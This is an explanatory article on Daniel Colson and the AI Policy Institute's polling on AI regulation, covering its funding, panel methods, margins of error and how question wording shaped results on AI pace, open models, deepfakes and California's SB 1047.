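# Daniel Colson and the AI Policy Institute's polling for AI regulation

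## Who Daniel Colson is, what he argues and how his institute polls

Daniel Colson is an entrepreneur and policy researcher who founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023. AIPI polls American voters about advanced artificial intelligence and uses the results to press for regulation. Colson also founded and directs the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a separate non-profit that lobbies Congress. AIPI has asked voters about slowing AI development, releasing powerful models, deepfakes, a California safety bill and federal rules that would override state AI laws. It usually reports large majorities in both parties favoring caution, and Colson relies heavily on those majorities when he makes his case to politicians. How well they support his case depends partly on the wording of each question and partly on factors common to all the polls, such as who runs and funds them and how respondents are recruited.

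Colson came to AI policy from business. He co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in countries with high inflation and little financial infrastructure, and CampusPA, a personal-assistant company. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) introduced itself in the summer of 2023 with a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The release's biography of Colson gives as much space to his research in sociology, history and military theory as to his business career. He helped the writer Samo Burja with *Great Founder Theory*, a manuscript on sociology, and studied how AI weapons might change military strategy and global political stability. The biography mentions no survey research, and AIPI hired an established firm, YouGov, to do the fieldwork for its first poll.

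### What Colson argues

At the launch, Colson said that the development of powerful and potentially harmful AI "is not an inevitability" and that policymakers can make rules on which AI experiments are worth the risks. He argued that people do not yet understand how the latest systems work or what dangers they carry, so society should choose how much risk to accept for the sake of progress. This would move the decision from companies to elected officials. If officials decide on the public's behalf, polls can give them a reason to act by showing what the public wants.

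In the same release, AIPI argued that politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because a strong majority of voters want that. It also conceded that voters cared less about AI than about other issues. That is a weakness in the strategy, since politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote.

The usual objection to Colson is that restraint in the US would give China the lead. In mid-2024 AIPI polled voters on a version of that argument and gave the results to TIME. Colson interpreted them to mean that voters do not see stopping AI as an option, think leaving industry unrestricted is risky, and want "some third way", meaning development with guardrails. The poll is evidence of what voters prefer, but the objection depends on whether Chinese developers would slow down too, which the poll cannot establish.

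Colson also said that people overwhelmingly choose the third way "when we present that in the polling". AIPI writes the descriptions of both the third way and its rivals. An option that promises both progress and safety, with no drawback mentioned, should beat most alternatives, so the result depends a good deal on whether the question includes a drawback.

Colson favours flexibility in how government acts. He told TIME that because Congress is slow, there is interest in delegating authority to existing agencies or a new one. He thought a Supreme Court ruling that summer had made this harder by limiting how far agencies can stretch broad laws to cover new circumstances. Chartable's *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson* summarises an earlier podcast interview in which he discussed the abuse of openly released models, the danger of regulatory capture,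 in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, and how AI might challenge the place of humans as the dominant thinkers.

AIPI's emphasis has shifted a little since 2023. Its launch release promoted "AI slowdown policies". *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on a June 2026 survey, presents the public as favouring safe deployment over both a ban and an absence of rules, which matches Colson's third way. The report also touches on AI that automates AI research. Its arguments for regulation include the fear that failures manageable today will become intolerable once people entrust AI systems with infrastructure, defence or "their own further development". It also gives the opposing case, that premature rules would forfeit gains in medicine and small business and cede ground to China.

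### Two organisations and their money

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was unusually frank about its purpose at its launch. It wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill that role. It would channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns and wants regulation. On its website, AIPI now calls itself an "independent research organization" that tracks opinion, studies policy and briefs journalists and officials. It no longer mentions pressure on that page, but it still promotes the same cause. In *New Polling* (2026), a release about voters in closely fought districts and states, AIPI describes its task as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI".

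AIPN, which AIPI calls its "sister advocacy organization", now does the lobbying. Mark Beall, who was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, directs AIPN's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that at a House hearing on AI and China, Representative Jill Tokuda took up Beall's testimony that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, is among the largest existential threats.

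AIPN's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which it signed on 15 July, lists the wide range of issues it now lobbies on, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, several bills on chip exports and the annual defence bills. AIPN also lobbied on federal funding for research into aligning and controlling AI, and on a basis in law for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within the government's standards agency. Its lobbyists include two former congressmen, Chris Stewart and Anderson Ferguson, and former aides to members of both parties. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, puts AIPN's lobbying costs for the first three quarters of 2025 at $349,000, including $85,000 for an outside firm, Skyline Capitol.

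The clearest public record of AIPI's funding concerns Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn gives through a process in which a panel of evaluators states how much value it sees in each further dollar for each applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $142,000 for AIPI, all of it from one of the three groups of evaluators. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $1,635,000, the second-largest sum on the list, including $200,000 already awarded as an early grant. The fund warns that some recommendations might never become grants. AIPN is on neither list.

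One man directs both the pollster and the lobby, and a donor who supports many AI-safety groups pays for at least part of the work. When AIPI released its 2026 polls of contested seats, it quoted Beall of AIPN, who called them "our polling". This is a conflict of interest, because the organisation that measures opinion gains if the results come out one way. It can benefit without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, what to set against the option it likes, and which result to put in the headline.

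Other AI pollsters have faced similar complaints. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research. ITIF objected that one question made respondents choose between helping workers and enriching technology companies, and that talk of a "rigged" economy had primed them. ITIF was not criticizing AIPI, but its first complaint applies to any poll whose author picks both alternatives.

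AIPI's answer is to disclose its questions and results. With the June 2026 report, it published the toplines (the overall results with the full wording of every question) and the crosstabs (the same results by party, age and other groups). It also states that it uses neutral ordering, balanced framing and "no advocacy-push items". This disclosure is very useful because a sceptical reader can inspect the questions and rerun them. It helps less in judging how AIPI chose its questions, since its own staff developed and reviewed them and the toplines don't show the ones they decided against.

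### From a web panel to a percentage

AIPI's June 2026 survey used a method typical of its recent work. AIPI bought access to opt-in online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey respondents. For a random sample, a pollster instead draws names or addresses by chance from the whole population, so that everyone has a known probability of selection. Panels are much cheaper and faster, and AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters in two days.

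Most of the policy questions were forced choices, in which respondents pick between stated positions, usually with a "not sure" option. Many people will agree to almost any proposal that sounds sensible, so asking them to weigh it against an alternative is more informative than asking only whether they support it. However, the result depends on the alternative offered. AIPI reports that it paired each option with its strongest objection, which is the right aim, but AIPI also decides which objection is strongest.

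AIPI also ran split-sample experiments, in which randomly chosen parts of the sample get different wordings of a question. Since the parts differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers measures the effect of the wording. This is about the best way for a pollster to answer the charge that its questions are loaded.

Critics often express that charge with the term "push poll", which has two meanings. Strictly, a push poll is persuasion disguised as a survey, in which a campaign calls thousands of voters to spread a damaging claim and has no interest in their answers. Loosely, the term covers any survey whose questions lean towards one answer. The strict meaning does not fit AIPI's polls, because AIPI interviews modest samples, weights the data and publishes the results. Whether the loose meaning fits has to be judged question by question.

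After the interviews, AIPI gives less weight to respondents who fail attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. It then weights the sample to match the electorate on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. For example, if people without a degree make up 60% of voters but only 40% of respondents, each of them counts as 1.5 people and each graduate as about 0.67. This corrects the balance of education in the sample, but it can't correct for differences between the people without degrees who join web panels and those who never would.

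YouGov did the fieldwork for AIPI's polls in 2023. By January 2026 AIPI was running its own web-panel surveys. One covered 2,830 likely voters in ten House districts, and another in February covered 3,969 in eight states.

### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is how far a poll result should vary through sampling chance alone, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, where the margin is widest, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With 1,007 respondents, this is ±3.1 percentage points, but AIPI reports ±4.2.

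Weighting most likely explains the difference. If some respondents count for several others, the result depends on fewer people than the headline sample size. A simple random sample with the reported margin would have 0.25 × (1.96/0.042)², or about 545, respondents. In the education example above, that correction would cut the effective sample from 1,007 to about 860. Several corrections together, plus attention checks, could plausibly account for the rest of the drop to 545. The same calculation for AIPI's other surveys shows a pattern.

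| Survey | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 | ±3.1 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| AIPI, June 2024 | 1,040 | ±3.0 | ±3.4 | about 830 |
| AIPI, House districts, January 2026 | 2,830 | ±1.8 | ±2.4 | about 1,670 |
| AIPI, Senate states, February 2026 | 3,969 | ±1.6 | ±2.1 | about 2,180 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 545 |

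Weighting reduced the YouGov survey's precision to that of a random sample nearly nine-tenths its size, and the 2026 surveys' precision to that of a random sample a little over half their size. AIPI deserves some credit for reporting the wider margin of error, since ignoring weighting would have allowed it to report ±3.1 points. The loss of precision matters most for subgroups. The June 2026 survey had about 339 Republicans, and if weighting reduces their precision as much as it does the whole sample's, their results have a margin of error of roughly ±7 points.

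The margin of error doesn't account for bias from question wording or the panel. It estimates only how far a result might move by chance if AIPI drew another sample in the same way and asked the same question. A slanted question, or a panel that attracts unusual people, would skew every such sample in the same way, so a larger sample wouldn't reduce either error. In June 2026, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across AIPI's own eight framings, a spread far beyond ±4.2, though the proposals differed in substance as well as phrasing.

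For a panel, even the narrow calculation assumes that people who join resemble people of the same age, education, vote and so on who do not. There is some reason to doubt this in polls about AI, because everyone on a web panel is comfortable enough online to take surveys there, and none of AIPI's five weighting targets measures how much a person uses or knows about technology. It is hard to guess which way this pushes the results. Fraud is another problem. The Pew Research Center's May 2026 *Q&A* on threats to polling describes respondents who do not answer in good faith and people who use AI to fake survey responses at scale. A current language model would easily pass the attention checks that should catch bored humans.

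AIPI's main evidence that its panels work is a 2023 validation study. It commissioned YouGov to put a set of AIPI's questions to the same target population in identical words, and it reports that the results "tracked closely across items", though its account of the method doesn't give the figures. This suggests that AIPI's recruitment and weighting produced results in line with those of a more experienced firm. But because the wording was identical, any slant in the questions would affect both sets of results, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. YouGov also draws on people who volunteer for online surveys, so the two could share a panel bias and still agree. The study also predates AI tools that can fake survey answers as cheaply and convincingly as today's can. AIPI could test for panel bias by putting the same questions to a random sample, and for slanted wording by putting differently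 worded questions to the same panel.

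## Polls on slowing AI, releasing powerful models and deepfakes

AIPI's best-known numbers still come from its launch poll, for which YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. AIPI reported that 72% wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. It also reported that 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% were mainly excited, and that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

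### The launch poll question by question

Sources give conflicting figures for two of the results. The opening of AIPI's release gives 83% as the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but its list of findings gives 86%. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* puts support for slowing AI at 72%, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* puts it at 82%. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that its editors updated until January 2024, lists the answers to each question.

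Among respondents, 28% thought it extremely likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. These add up to 86%, so the 83% was probably a slip, though the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) still has it on its home page. Without the "somewhat likely" answers, the total is 53%. The 76% similarly combines respondents who were extremely (24%), very (19%) and somewhat (33%) concerned about a threat to human existence. Anyone somewhat concerned about a threat presumably thinks it possible, so AIPI's paraphrase is defensible, but 43%, the share who were extremely or very concerned, is a better estimate of how many voters were seriously worried.

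AIPI's 72–8 figure for slowing AI seems to combine the support from one question with the opposition from another. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. In a question without arguments, 72% wanted to slow development and deployment and 12% wanted them to go faster. The mismatch changes little, since the slower option won by a wide margin in both questions. The ten-point gap in support could come from the arguments or from the milder option. Someone content with the current pace could endorse going "slowly and deliberately" more easily than slowing down.

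The same voters were less enthusiastic about stronger measures. They agreed by 62% to 26% that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, and they supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research by 49% to 25%. Republicans backed the pause two to one, according to the AI Policy Institute. The overall 24-point lead is large for a drastic policy, but treating the 82% as support for a law would overestimate that support by about 33 points.

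### How the choices offered change the answer on pace

As AI Impacts records them, neither AIPI question included an option for saying the current pace was fine. When the research firm Public First offered that option in March 2023, 39% wanted AI development to continue at about the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. Later that year, people judged the pace of development in the AIMS survey, which tracks attitudes to AI and its moral status. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% thought it was too fast, 30% thought it was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow.

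Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a poll that gave respondents two options and no "unsure" answer. Companies could create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, or develop it quickly and make mistakes along the way. Respondents chose the slower approach by 77% to 23%. The wording probably favored that choice, since the alternative explicitly included making mistakes.

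More recent polls with a middle option have found that a majority of respondents think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63%. A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* found 65% overall, with 71% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC had found 64%.

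| Poll | Slower, or too fast now | Same pace, or about right | Faster, or too slow now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| AIPI, July 2023, no arguments | 72% | no such option | 12% |
| AIPI, July 2023, after arguments | 82% | no such option | 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | no such option | 23% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
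| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In 2023, AIPI found a large majority for slowing AI partly because it didn't offer a middle option. Still, opinion did lean toward slowing AI, since even in Public First's poll three-quarters of those who wanted a change of pace wanted a slower one. By 2026, the majority no longer depended on leaving out the middle option. It doesn't depend on opt-in panels either, because Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels by drawing addresses at random. Even so, a person can think AI is moving too fast and oppose a law to slow it, perhaps because they distrust the government that would enforce it.

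On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults about a recent open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders warned of "profound risks" and called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% supported a pause. The question gave only one side. YouGov then compared three versions of the question in a split-sample test on about 1,000 new respondents. Support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the case for a pause and 60% with the case on both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect.

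That conclusion is a bit too strong. With about 330 people in each group, chance alone could put two groups 7 points apart, so the experiment rules out a large effect but can't detect a small one. The one-sided introduction also produced 69% in one sample and 61% in the next, a bigger gap than any between the three wordings. YouGov varied only the introduction, and the polls on pace suggest that the list of possible answers matters much more.

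AIPI's early polls drew a similar complaint in online discussions. Some readers thought its long questions, which put paragraphs of argument before the choice, leaned towards caution. The reply was that AIPI also asked plenty of short questions without this fault, and that the margins were too wide for any rewording to reverse. The reply is right about which side wins on pace, since no poll in the table has more people wanting AI to go faster than slower. But wording can mislead without reversing a result. In 2023, public support for slowing AI could be a third or four-fifths, depending on how the question was worded.

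### AIPI's series on concern and excitement

AIPI has repeatedly asked whether respondents are more concerned or more excited about AI, which gives a rough series over time. The share more concerned was 62% in July 2023, 50% in January 2025 and 56% in June 2026. The share more excited was 21%, 25% and 18% in the same polls.

AIPI changed its samples and its question between these polls, so the apparent dip and recovery in concern may not reflect changes in opinion. YouGov supplied the 2023 sample. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* shows that the January 2025 sample came from web panels and consisted of 1,228 "respondents", while the other two polls sampled voters or likely voters. The January 2025 poll asked whether people were more excited about growth in AI "or more concerned". In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the question ended with "more concerned about the risks", which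 brings risks to mind just before people answer. AIPI had also added a "not sure" option, which 6% chose. The rise in concern from 2025 to 2026 is only just larger than sampling error would explain, so the new ending could account for all of it.

In the AI Policy Institute's latest poll, 41% of voters under 35 expressed concern, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Concern was also higher among women (65%) than among men (47%).

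Pew's version of the question is a useful comparison because it lets people say they are equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2023) asked it roughly two weeks after AIPI's launch poll and found 52% more concerned and 10% more excited. With the extra option, both shares were about ten points lower than in AIPI's poll. Since far fewer people were excited to begin with, the ratio of concerned to excited was five to one in Pew's poll and three to one in AIPI's. On this question, AIPI's wording doesn't seem to have exaggerated the public's worry. Pew's series is also more consistent, and it shows the more-concerned share rising sharply from 38% in December 2022 to 52% eight months later.

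### Open models, terrorists and rivals

After polling on the pace of AI, AIPI turned in September 2023 to who should have access to it. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters, who read brief arguments and then chose whether "we should open source powerful AI models". The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% were against, 23% were in favour and 30% took neither side.

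Open-sourcing an AI model usually means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer or train it further for a new purpose. AIPI wrote in a note to the release that it left "weights" out of the question because most respondents probably wouldn't know the word, and that it accepted "a slight cost of technical precision". The loss of precision may have been more than slight, because someone who doesn't know what open-sourcing a model involves has to guess from the arguments and the word "powerful". Even TIME, in its article on a later AIPI poll, described open-source AI as the release of source code. AIPI could have avoided the jargon and kept the meaning by asking whether companies should publish models for anyone to download and change.

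In the same survey, voters put keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors ahead of providing its benefits to everyone by a much bigger margin, 65% to 22%, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. A voter could give that answer and still agree with supporters of open models, who argue that openness encourages innovation and weakens the monopoly power of the largest technology companies, and that these gains are worth some misuse.

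Colson's reply concerns proliferation. He said in September 2023 that voters were wary of powerful models spreading "to anyone who can get their hands on them", and a few months later he said that without accountability for developers there would be "no putting the genie back in the bottle". This is a serious argument against publishing weights in particular, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. AIPI's question about bad actors doesn't test this argument, because the question doesn't mention publication or whether anyone could undo it.

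In the June 2024 poll that AIPI gave to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The poll defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which seems to leave little reason to choose speed except to win a race. Another question asked whether the US should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, or build one quickly to outpace China. Respondents still preferred caution, but by 50% to 23%. The mention of terrorists in the first question probably explains some of the drop in support, but not all of it, because the policy in the second question is also more ambitious.

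AIPI's questions on exports are better evidence because they presented voters with a drawback. In June 2024, 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. In January 2025 the result was 63% to 15%, even though the question included the objections that export controls would favour large AI companies over small ones and would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". However, the threat to open models was one clause in a longer list of objections, and the case for the ban mentioned both China and terrorists. The result shows that voters will accept some risk to open models for the sake of security, but not what they think of publishing a model at home.

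The preference for security over innovation has grown in AIPI's polls, but the wording of the question has also changed. In January 2025, 52% prioritized keeping powerful models from America's enemies and 27% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate. On 10–11 June 2026 the split was 71% to 17%, after AIPI had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the security option. A week later, AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) recorded 67% to 21% with "national security" in place of that phrase. In AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), Colson said that voters consistently put security first "when security and commercial innovation are framed as competing priorities". AP-NORC instead asked people to rate goals one at a time. About 80% thought it highly important for the government to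 keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

A March 2024 poll is another reason to treat these answers with caution. AIPI described models that could do both good and harm, and let voters choose between regulated development, free development by private companies and no development. In AIPI's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, 33% said a model that could advance medical research and also create more powerful biological weapons should never be developed, while 51% said the same of a model that could write elegantly and also send scam emails. Biological weapons are the greater danger, so voters seem to have been weighing how much they wanted each benefit, and to have valued medical research more than elegant writing. The majority also rejected something close to the chatbots that millions of people were already using, so "never" may have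 expressed disapproval more than a considered wish for a ban.

The 47–23 result is therefore AIPI's only direct measure of opinion on open-weight models. It suggests that opponents outnumbered supporters in 2023 but fell short of a majority. The question left out the central fact, and nearly a third of voters had no view.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video made with AI) are easier to poll about because people can picture them. In July 2023, 76% of voters wanted AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin and 9% did not. In September, 77% supported a law requiring political adverts to disclose their use of AI and 10% opposed it. Strong supporters made up 64% of all voters.

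In its later polls, the AI Policy Institute followed the news and asked more about who should be liable for harm. In January 2024, after pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread online, it found that 84% of voters favoured outlawing such images when the subject hasn't consented. It also found that 91% would hold the individuals who used the models liable, and 87% would hold the companies behind the models liable.

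The AI Policy Institute ran the next month's poll after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire. Support for liability fell as the questions became more specific. AIPI reported that 84% would hold companies liable if people used their models to make fake political content, while 4% would not. Legislation to that effect had 70% in favour and 13% against. When AIPI named ElevenLabs, the company whose voice software produced the call, 66% would hold it liable and 14% opposed this. Yet AIPI began its release by claiming that more than 80% wanted ElevenLabs held liable. This error overstated support for AIPI's position, whereas the 83% in its launch release understated it. Together, the errors look more like carelessness than a policy of exaggeration, but they are a good reason to check the toplines before quoting a headline.

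The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has tested the policies on deepfakes with more balanced questions. It briefs respondents and shows them the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, after experts from both sides have reviewed the text. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 80% support for banning deepfakes in political adverts and 80% for labelling all publicly shared deepfakes. In 2024 the figures were 84% and 83%. These are as high as AIPI's results, so one-sided wording is unlikely to explain AIPI's majorities on disclosure. But the Maryland survey shares AIPI's other weakness, since its respondents also came from opt-in panels, some of them through Cint.

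Free speech is the main objection to such rules. In June 2025 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, published *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation*, which found that 81% of respondents were concerned that officials might abuse rules on AI election content to suppress criticism, and that 47% put free political speech first even if some deceptive content slipped through. It also found that 77% wanted free speech to be the government's main priority in AI law, but 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech. Many respondents must have agreed with both. A ban on political deepfakes would force them to choose between the two, which a labelling rule avoids by leaving the content up.

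## Six polls on one California bill, SB 1047

In 2024 pollsters could ask Californians about a specific bill instead of AI regulation in general. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to developers who spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one (training an existing model further). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says they would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a weapon or a cyberattack that did over $500 million in damage. They would also have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut down any model under their control. According to Bustamante, who summarised the bill's history for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 in late August, and then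 the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Both sides commissioned polls while the bill was pending. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, paid for the first, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) followed with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July, a second poll in early August, and a third whose headline result appeared in The American Prospect at the end of August. The firm Bold Decision ran a survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, and Rosenblatt (2024), a partner at the firm, wrote it up in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Finally, Colson wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which AIPI published as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative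 Poll*.

| Sponsor and date (2024) | Sample | Key wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | Companies must "add reasonable safeguards"; no argument against | 77% | — |
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 voters | "Appropriate precautions"; opponents call supporters "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | Safety tests and liability; the charge of fear-mongering again | 65% | 25% |
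| Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | Fines on "small startup companies"; no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | — | Same opening as in July | 70% | — |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Audits and "a new state board"; opponents warn of "centralization of power" | 62% | 25% |

### Wording for and against the bill

Support for the bill differed by 37 points between the early-August AIPI poll and the Chamber's poll, which took place within about a week of each other. The two pollsters described the bill very differently. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, and opinion can't have moved that far in a week.

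Bold Decision began preparing its respondents one question before it raised SB 1047. It told them that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, and asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. It then said SB 1047 would create an agency to determine how companies can develop AI models, and would require small startups to "potentially pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats". It followed this with only one argument, that such rules could drive companies and jobs out of California.

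The part about startups was wrong as well as one-sided, since most people wouldn't call a company that spends over $100 million training a single model a small startup. According to Brookings, the belief that the bill covered small businesses, startups and academics may be the most widespread misrepresentation of it. Rosenblatt also wrote that voters expressed "great concern" that the bill would hamper innovation, but none of the five questions in the memo was about that. Only 46% opposed the bill after this introduction, which is a little surprising.

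Wiener called it a push poll question and told The American Prospect that it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the language came directly from the bill, and pointed to its text on financial penalties. Her reply justifies the mention of fines but not the claim about who would pay them. The Chamber's poll fits the looser sense of "push poll", a slanted survey, but not the strict sense, because Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and the Chamber eventually published the questions.

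A milder version of the same charge applies to the bill's supporters. David Binder Research told voters that companies would have to test powerful systems before release and add safeguards if a system could, for example, shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. This description of the bill's purpose was fair but mentioned no costs or objections. Support rose to 82% after respondents heard more about the main provisions. The recruitment was better than the wording. The firm drew its sample from the voter file and interviewed people by phone as well as online, in English and Spanish, so its 77% figure doesn't depend on a web panel.

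Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another co-sponsor, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Two weeks later Economic Security Project Action, for which Olle also spoke, commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey of 1,136 registered voters. It reused the May description almost word for word and again left out the case against the bill. Support was 78%, with 12% opposed and 10% unsure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose signing and 20% rejection. Opposition grew by eight points and support by only two, so most of the people who had been unsure probably chose rejection. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) nonetheless put the 80% in its headline.

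AIPI's July question was more balanced than any of these. It gave supporters' fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then opponents' fears about innovation, companies leaving the state, and harm to small and open-source developers. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that AIPI "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", and called the Chamber's question "really badly biased". But AIPI had opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", which questions their motives and could make the opponents look unreasonable. AIPI also described the bill gently, saying developers would be liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions", which is hard to object to. It didn't mention that the bill would create a new state office.

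### What the July respondents would and would not endorse

Even with the sample held fixed, support for SB 1047 in July depended on what AIPI asked people to endorse.

| Question, July 2024 | Yes | No | Not sure | Yes, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety measures for advanced AI | 74% | 5% | 20% | 94% |
| Support SB 1047 | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Newsom should sign it | 52% | 14% | 34% | 79% |
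| Your state legislators should vote for it | 47% | 15% | 38% | 76% |

Support fell from 74% for a goal to 59% for a bill presented with an opposing argument. It was also lower for provisions that would build something new in government, with 53% wanting a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers and 54% wanting a public cloud computing platform for AI research.

Between the second and fourth rows, support fell by 12 points, but opposition also fell, and more people answered "not sure". The lower support figures suggest that many people who liked the description of the bill were reluctant to tell a politician what to do about it. They aren't evidence of hidden opposition, because about three-quarters of those who gave an opinion backed the bill however AIPI worded the question.

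AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported the 52% but not the 47%. It also said that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, although 51% is lower than the overall figure of 59%. It left out the overall result among Republicans, who supported the bill by 44% to 33%. Colson called the poll a "decisive public mandate". The release emphasized tech workers, who backed the bill by 64% to 17%, but AIPI's margin of ±5.2 points for the full sample is what a random sample of only about 355 people would have. Even if a fifth of the respondents worked in tech, the margin for their results would be roughly ±12 points.

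The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) brought the July results to a wider audience. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, said the results confirmed that a "disinformation effort" against the bill had had little impact. A single poll can't show that, because measuring a change in opinion requires an earlier poll with the same wording. The only earlier poll, from May, had found 77% support with a much friendlier question. Neither the drop to 59% in July nor the size of the July majority is therefore evidence of whether the opponents' campaign was working.

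### The August rise and Anthropic's amendments

Support in AIPI's polls then rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August. The two polls had margins of error of 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin for the change between them is √(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points. The six-point rise is smaller than that, so it could easily be chance.

The share of people without an opinion changed more clearly, falling from 22% to 10%, when chance would explain a difference of only about five points. Support for each of the main safety provisions also rose by nine or ten points. Publicity may have helped people make up their minds, or the August sample may have contained people readier to answer. Opposition to the bill rose nearly as much as support, so its lead went only from 39 points to 40. Support of 70% in late August is far enough above July's figure that chance is an unlikely explanation, but without the opposition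 figure it is impossible to tell whether the lead grew or the undecided group shrank again.

AIPI used the early-August poll in a live dispute. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had proposed changes to the bill, and the AI Policy Institute reported that voters rejected them:

- 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred liability only after a catastrophe.
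- 69% wanted broad protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and 17% wanted it narrower.
- 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16% wanted to remove it.
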